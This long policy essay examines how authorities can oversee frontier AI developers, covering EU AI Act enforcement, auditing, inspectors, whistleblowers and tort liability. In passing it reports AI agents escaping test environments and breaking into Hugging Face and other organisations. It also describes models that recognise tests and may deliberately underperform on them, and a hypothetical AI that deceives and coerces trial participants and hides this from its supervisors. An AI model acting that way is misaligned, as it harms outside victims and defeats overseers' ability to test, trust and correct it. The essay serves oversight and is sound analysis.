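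If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. This power is much stronger than anything in the state laws because someone other than the developer or its chosen auditor can test the model, but the evaluators still need the developer to give them access.

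After that, the Commission can request changes under Article 93. It can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often end an investigation by offering remedies.

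Each step depends on the developer doing what the Commission requests. None of these articles lets officials enter a data centre, copy the logs or switch off a model themselves. MLex (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, saying that "the height of the EU AI Office's powers is the ability to impose fines". Scannell adds that even a power to restrict models might not matter if people could still reach them over the internet. This would be especially true of a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

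The Commission's experience before August 2026 shows how slowly it can get access to a model when the company is not obliged to give it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without reaching that stage. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after months of requests, The Next Web reports. A developer that delayed for that long today would risk a fine, but the Commission might still wait as long for the model.

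The Commission has some sources of information besides the developer. Its AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, and another for businesses that build products on the companies' models. These could give the Commission its first hint that a developer's answers were false.

### What refusal costs

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for all four cases it lists: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and denying access to a model for an evaluation. Commentators nonetheless disagree about the maximum for refusing to cooperate. Christoph gives a lower figure of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for a developer that ignores a request for information or denies access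 to a model. This matches the Act's separate limit for companies that mislead national authorities, which may be where Christoph's figures came from.

The difference matters to a developer whose internal documents would prove a serious breach. Suppose its turnover last year was €50 billion. Handing over the documents exposes it to a fine of up to €1.5 billion, or 3% of turnover. If the maximum for refusing were 1%, the developer could cap its risk at €500 million by withholding them. With the same 3% limit for both, refusing doesn't lower the maximum fine. Refusing may still be the better choice for the developer, because the Commission could fine it less than the maximum, and the breach itself would be harder to prove. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the Commission could later add a second fine for the breach.

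Two details weaken the threat of a 3% fine. The limit is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so a developer whose revenue has since grown tenfold faces a maximum of only 0.3% of its current turnover. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it sets no rate for them. A developer might therefore choose to pay a single fine to keep a model on the market.

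The process also takes time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies should have these protections against mistakes, but a model can become obsolete before the case ends.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

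The Commission's first cases will test whether these powers cover a developer's internal tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment and given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the incidents before going public.

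*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act's new powers. The Commission also decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the incidents were insufficient and sent both companies further requests, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November.

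Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models before they reach the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to stay inside a contained environment. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a developer whose agent escaped had put it into service.

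A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission has compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption covers escaped models.

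Even if the courts accepted the official's reading, it would make prevention difficult. However careless the developer had been, the Commission could act against a dangerous test only after the model had escaped, and only if the effects reached the EU. A developer whose agents attacked a company with no European business might never have to answer for the test.

Another argument does not depend on an escape. KultureGeek explains that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the developer breached the Act when it planned the test badly, and the escape is only evidence of the breach. But the developer could reply that this duty also applies only to models on the market, and the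 models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

The Commission also has to consider how the American government would react. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, The Next Web reports. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could set off a similar dispute, and both companies know that when they decide how fully to answer the Commission's questions.

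## How can an authority check what a developer tells it?

The European Commission's inquiries began with questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. A developer stores its models, the logs of what they did and the results of its tests. If it reports nothing, an authority may have no reason to investigate, so a developer's chance of being fined often depends on what it reports.

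Developers also miss their own problems. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automatic filter, which led it to raise an earlier estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. An authority that asked about the filter during those months would probably have received an honest but wrong answer.

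An authority therefore needs evidence from other people, such as auditors, inspectors, employees and victims, or from tests that it runs itself.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report, but the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

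Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
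3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of these plants to compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

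Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the limit. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually were.

The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from picking more honest auditors.

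About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off electricity, for them. Duflo and colleagues ran this experiment alongside their study in the same state that found extra inspections barely improved compliance.

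Bad audits can greatly weaken deterrence. Auditors reported only about one in eight of the plants that were over the particulate limit. If the regulator had relied on these audits alone, the probability of a fine would have been at most 0.12, so to deter pollution the fine would have had to be more than eight times what a plant gained by polluting.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone occasionally repeats the readings, and a randomly assigned auditor can take a bribe if nobody repeats them.

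The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. About 30% of plants submitted no report in either year, a similar share to before. Some said the requirement did not apply to them, and others risked the penalty.

### Auditors that a developer chooses

Frontier developers also choose who examines them. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its safety practices, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that evaluators placed inside developers should have no other significant business with them. The Gujarat results support this. Accenture may do honest work, but if Anthropic disliked the result, Accenture could lose their joint business as well as the audit fee.

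Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure, because an evaluator still needs access and a developer can decline to invite it back. The nonprofit METR took no money for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI had the right to redact their report, though the investigators said it cut nothing important to their conclusions.

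To apply the Gujarat reforms to AI, an authority could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests or reread some of the transcripts. The developer would have to preserve the model that the first team examined, because it might otherwise replace that model before the second team arrived.

Finding enough auditors would be harder. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, but few people can audit a frontier developer, and developers often want to hire those who can. Of the people who worked with Ziosi on the report about California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports.

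### Auditing the company or auditing its plan

Even an honest, independent auditor may be checking something that matters little. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are compliance reviews.

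Compliance reviews can help because staff may prepare more carefully when they expect one, and may tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior management. But a reviewer who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm only that a company has a rule about, for example, monitoring dangerous tests. To find out whether anyone follows the rule, the reviewer has to interview staff and examine the monitoring system.

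Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review. In the least demanding version, the reviewer uses only material about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. A bad result does not delay any release. Even in the most demanding version, the company delays only certain actions until it complies in key areas.

Developers can justify some limits on access. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its model weights could leak that information or have it stolen. Homewood and colleagues suggest recording which files reviewers open and letting them read the most sensitive ones only in a secure room. These measures protect the information without keeping it from the reviewer, so a developer that rejects them should have to explain why.

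An adequacy review would tell an authority more, but it is much harder to do. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that much of the talk about auditing AI safety is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

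This weakens the comparison with Gujarat. Engineers there could repeat a reading and show that the auditor's figure was wrong, but two competent teams can study the same AI model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. An authority would therefore struggle to prove that an auditor had been too lenient, or to pay auditors for accuracy. For now, it could probably base a penalty more easily on a compliance review, even though an adequacy review might reveal a greater danger.

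### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claims about risk. One (METR, 2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated AI research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

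In its next risk report, a 186-page document from August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions.

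METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

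METR's criticism is more persuasive than its agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the developer's account, which would be more likely to understate the risk than overstate it. Their reassurance may also soon be out of date, because models that are safe mainly because their abilities are limited become less safe as they improve. Anyone who had read only the public report would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring. METR could correct that impression, but the public still can't examine the examples behind its judgement.

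On 5 November METR published a second review of the August report. Anthropic gave it much more access this time, sharing a private version of the report and extensive internal data and letting METR interview its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

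METR saw more this time, but the public could check less of its reasoning. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

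Those are good reasons to keep information from competitors, but not from an authority that can keep it confidential. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An authority with the legal power to demand information from the developer could use such a notice to decide what to demand.

Preparing for an outsider's visit can also make a developer examine its own records more closely, even if it has good reasons not to look for its failures. Anthropic found the three break-ins by Claude that it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company discovered the set in August while collecting material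 for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

### Inspectors who stay on site

An auditor usually arrives after the activity being audited, on a date the company knows. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly on the day of the visit. Resident inspectors also see how a site runs on days when nobody has prepared for an inspection.

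The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The company has to provide office space and unrestricted access, and it must not warn staff that an inspector is on the way. Large American banks also have teams of government examiners who work on site all year.

Inspectors on site can still miss what a company leaves out. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had resident inspectors, but its operator had misled the regulator about the condition of the lid and how well staff had inspected it. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office, even though dozens of examiners were on site at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important information about the trades from its reports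 to the examiners.

Under its newest arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic has given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

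These terms are far better than the ones METR had for its October review. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks METR's access to Anthropic looks weak compared with bank supervision. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a government that can demand records and order changes, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. Under proposals to place government evaluators inside developers, access would no longer depend on the developer's agreement.

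An AI developer's internal safety team may face pressure before a release, even if its members are honest and highly skilled. The US Federal Aviation Administration faces this risk with Boeing, because it lets some of the company's employees certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet safety rules. The agency adopted this arrangement partly because Boeing had far more engineers who understood the aircraft, and AI developers have a similar advantage over authorities. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the certifying employees who responded had perceived undue pressure. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that Boeing had also withheld crucial information about a flight-control system from the regulator.

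### Employees who report

Employees can tell an authority about problems that no inspector would have thought to look for. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. About four in five of the employees who came forward under their own names said they lost their jobs or had their duties changed significantly.

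California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does pay whistleblowers, who can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties in a case where these exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 for one violation, and an employee of a frontier developer may own shares worth much more. 10% of a $2 billion fine would be $200 million. A reward that large would tempt almost anyone, though it might also encourage people to make weak accusations or wait for a violation to get worse.

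A developer can influence how much its employees know and how freely they speak. It can restrict a sensitive project to a small team, which makes a leak less likely and a leaker easier to identify. It can also use contracts to discourage people from speaking out. In 2024, former employees revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry.

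Some employees speak out anyway. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Criticism from someone in that position gives an authority good reason to investigate. But Robinson's main complaint was about culture, and an authority would need evidence of a specific breach before it could fine a developer.

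Whistleblowers also help little when everyone involved makes the same honest mistake. For example, the OpenAI staff who decided on 27 June that the test could continue had no reason to report their decision.

### Comparing developers' reports with victims' reports

Victims can reveal incidents that a developer has hidden or missed. If an authority collects reports from both, it can also use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents neither has reported. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

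Suppose developers report 40 break-ins by their AI agents in a year, victims report 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The developers have then reported 12 of the victims' 30 incidents, or 40%. If they report the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. A dishonest developer could break that assumption by reporting only the incidents that victims had already noticed. If all the developers did this, both lists would contain the same 30 incidents. The estimated total would be 30, and the developers would appear to have reported everything.

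An authority could make this harder by keeping victims' reports secret until developers had filed their own. But secrecy could also slow developers in tracing attacks to their own agents. OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents only after Hugging Face had published its account of the intrusion, and might have taken longer without it.

Victims' reports also leave gaps that no comparison can fill, because some victims may never notice an attack. Others may not know whose model attacked them, as happened with Hugging Face, so an authority would have to match the time and technical traces of the attack with developers' logs.

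### Tests run by the authority

An authority can depend less on other people's accounts if it tests a model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and publicly reported an incident during its cybersecurity testing. This gave the government evidence about the model's behaviour that did not come from Anthropic.

The developer usually supplies the model that an authority tests. It could provide an older version, add safeguards that are missing from the version its staff use, or delay access until the result no longer matters. The authority therefore needs to confirm that it is testing the model the developer uses.

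Even the right product may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

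An AI model may hide its abilities from testers without anyone at the company planning it. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise. A model could then deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or because humans told it to. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even if the developer has been honest. More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't perfectly measure whether models recognise a test.

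The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars could drive them on ordinary roads. An authority can similarly test a released model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer. The authority could not have done this with the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released it. It would first have needed to know that the prototype existed, and then to get access from OpenAI.

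## Can lawsuits make a developer careful?

People harmed by an AI developer can sue it under tort law, which lets them claim compensation for injury or property damage. They don't need the developer's permission, as an auditor does to inspect it, or a regulator with the staff and will to act. For example, a victim can sue for negligence even if the attorney general declines to enforce the state's AI safety act. American states impose a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that AI developers already face considerable liability, even where legislatures haven't passed AI laws.

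### From harm to payment

A suit for damages can start only after somebody has been harmed. The victim then has to find out that an AI model was involved, prove that a particular developer caused the harm, and collect the money. If victims have an even chance of succeeding at each of these three steps, the developer pays for only one in eight of the harms it causes.

Victims do not always know which developer to sue. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but it did not know whom to sue until OpenAI came forward. Proving the cause gets harder when one company trained the model, another adapted it, and a customer gave it instructions, because each can blame the others.

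Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment. Most viable claims settle first, so courts issue few rulings from which other developers could learn what the law requires. But years of litigation are expensive and distracting, and a company may take precautions just to avoid them.

Once a lawsuit is under way, the victim's lawyers can demand the developer's internal documents and question its employees under oath, which most outsiders have no right to do. If the developer repeatedly refuses to cooperate, a judge can fine it or even treat the disputed facts as proved. But the victim first needs enough evidence to get the case that far.

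### Negligence

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Some scholars say a company is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this formula as debated. Suppose isolating a test properly costs $1 million and would remove a 2% chance of $200 million in damage. The expected harm is $4 million, so by this formula a developer that skips the precaution is negligent.

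Juries rarely have such exact numbers, so they rely on expert witnesses, industry custom and any safety laws that apply. A developer that ignores a common industry precaution will have trouble defending itself, and breaking a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred can be close to conclusive proof of negligence. This could make weak statutes matter more. A developer that ignores its own safety framework risks a penalty of at most $1 million under SB 53, but the same breach might help a victim win far larger damages. Courts normally treat obeying the rules as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence.

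Expert testimony may be less reliable in AI than in most industries, because many leading AI researchers have close ties to the companies they would be judging.

Developers' best defence is often that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because an agent that acts on its own can do things its developer did not predict. A developer can also argue that the real cause was a user who jailbroke the model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that weak safeguards would not help a developer avoid liability.

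Frontier developers have warned about their products for years, which undermines the defence that a harm was unforeseeable. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that she reported the user and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. If she can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to call what followed unforeseeable. Still, courts in different states may disagree about what counts as foreseeable for AI, as they have for gun manufacturers.

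Negligence liability strengthens the incentive Arlen described for companies not to look for dangers, because a memo about a danger can later prove that the company knew of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to study their risks, count such studies as evidence of care, or hold developers liable however careful they were.

### Strict liability and product liability

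Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

Judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Frontier AI might qualify, since only a few companies develop it and the harm could be enormous. But courts are reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. They also usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. Strict liability would therefore fit a model that escapes from its developer's own computers, as in July,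 better than a released model that a customer misuses.

Victims can also sue under product liability law. Though often called strict, product liability has moved back towards negligence, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). It remains strict for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its design. For a design defect, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and for a warning defect, that the warnings were inadequate. Complaints about AI models mostly concern design and warnings, so victims may still have to argue about reasonableness.

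Plaintiffs first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is one only if it is part of a physical product. That may be changing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court let product liability and negligence claims about the design of an algorithm go ahead, without deciding who was right. Florida's suit against OpenAI will raise the same issue for a chatbot.

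*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that product liability fits best when a model works like a tool and is defective, and less well when an agent has planned and acted over a long period. Because product liability covers things that companies sell or distribute, it would probably not have covered the unreleased prototype that helped attack Hugging Face.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability mainly because it encourages safety research. A developer can satisfy a negligence standard by adopting established safety practices, but these may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable models reliably safe. A developer that has to pay for every harm it causes gains by inventing better practices. Under strict liability, a jury also doesn't have to decide how a reasonable company would have built a test environment.

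The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its models do but collect only part of the benefit. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that letting a company impose risks on strangers is a badly targeted subsidy. This seems right in principle, though it depends on governments actually providing the subsidies.

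### Shavell's four grounds for choosing

Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, while van der Merwe and colleagues would use it to support regulation. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

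The best argument for liability is that frontier developers understand their models better than regulators do, so they can choose cheaper and more effective precautions than a rulebook would require. But they may still know too little to choose well. OpenAI, for example, was unaware for about a week that its own agents had broken into another company.

Errors in estimating damages also make dangerous releases more likely. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would bring any developer $300 million in profit and $500 million in expected damages. Five developers estimate the damages at $100 million, $300 million, $500 million, $700 million and $900 million. Their average estimate is correct, but the first developer releases the model because it expects the profit to exceed the damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder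 tends to have overestimated the prize. A rule that binds every developer, regardless of what the developer believes about its own model, would help.

A frontier developer could easily pay to rebuild a few hacked servers, but it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. This limit is a reason to use liability for everyday harms and regulation for catastrophes.

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Weil argues that harm from AI will usually be easier to trace than harm from greenhouse gases, where no one can link a particular flood to a particular power plant. A cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals would certainly attract investigators. But a developer is much safer from lawsuits if its model costs a million people $20 each, or if the victims live in a country whose judgments American courts won't enforce. Some harms, such as the spread of political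 disinformation, rarely give anyone a claim for damages.

Liability saves money compared with regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. The saving is large when thousands of companies each pose a small risk. It is much smaller for frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to inspect, and a single trial over a model's safety could take years and require expensive experts.

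Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Dangerous AI tests seem to fit that description. Lawsuits could still deal with smaller harms that regulators hadn't thought to prohibit, and give developers a reason to do more than the rules require.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when a company cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, which is the counterpart in lawsuits of Coffee's deterrence trap. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.1%.

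For society, the expected harm falls from $10 billion a year to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth $9 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $100 billion. Its own expected loss falls from $1 billion to $0.1 billion, a saving of only $0.9 billion:

(1% − 0.1%) × $100 billion = $0.9 billion.

The developer therefore leaves out a precaution that is worth more than four times its cost. This calculation assumes that victims always win and collect everything the company has.

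Only a company worth more than about $222 billion would pay for this precaution. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring implied a value of about $500 billion, and a company worth that much would save $4.5 billion. The largest developers may therefore have enough to lose to take the precaution, at least against this disaster. But if such a company expected to pay in only one case out of eight, its saving would fall to about $560 million, and it would skip the precaution too. Smaller developers have too little to lose even at much lower levels of harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among start-ups that sell AI legal advice, many of which have little money.

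The threat of lawsuits gives a developer even less reason to limit a disaster than to prevent one. If the developer could reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion without changing the 1% risk, that would be worth $8 billion a year to everyone else. It would be worth nothing to a company valued at $100 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it. Weil argues in Noema that a company in this position has no financial reason to care about further harm.

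The problem also affects which projects a developer starts. Shavell (2005) shows that people who could not pay for the harm they might cause take part in risky activities too often. Suppose a project brings the $100 billion company $5 billion a year and carries the same 1% risk. Its expected harm is $10 billion, but the company goes ahead because its own expected cost is only $1 billion.

A developer can try to avoid paying damages by moving its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but usually only if it has abused the legal separation between the two companies.

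Strict liability doesn't solve this. In the example, it can even give a slightly weaker incentive than negligence. Suppose the precaution costs $0.95 billion instead of $2 billion. Under strict liability, it saves the developer $0.9 billion, because some risk of paying remains. Under negligence, it saves the full $1 billion, because a careful developer owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The developer would therefore buy the precaution only under negligence. But *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking in a model where precautions cost money, so this ranking is not a general rule.

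Courts may add to the shortfall, since judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair. Insurance could make more money available, but perhaps not enough. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

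### Punitive damages for a near miss

An authority can fine someone for a dangerous act that has not hurt anyone, as Polinsky and Shavell suggested for the substandard chemical tank. Weil wants lawsuits to do something similar. When a model causes harm that the developer can afford to pay for, and the way it happened suggests it could have been a catastrophe, the court would also make the developer pay for having risked the catastrophe.

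In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

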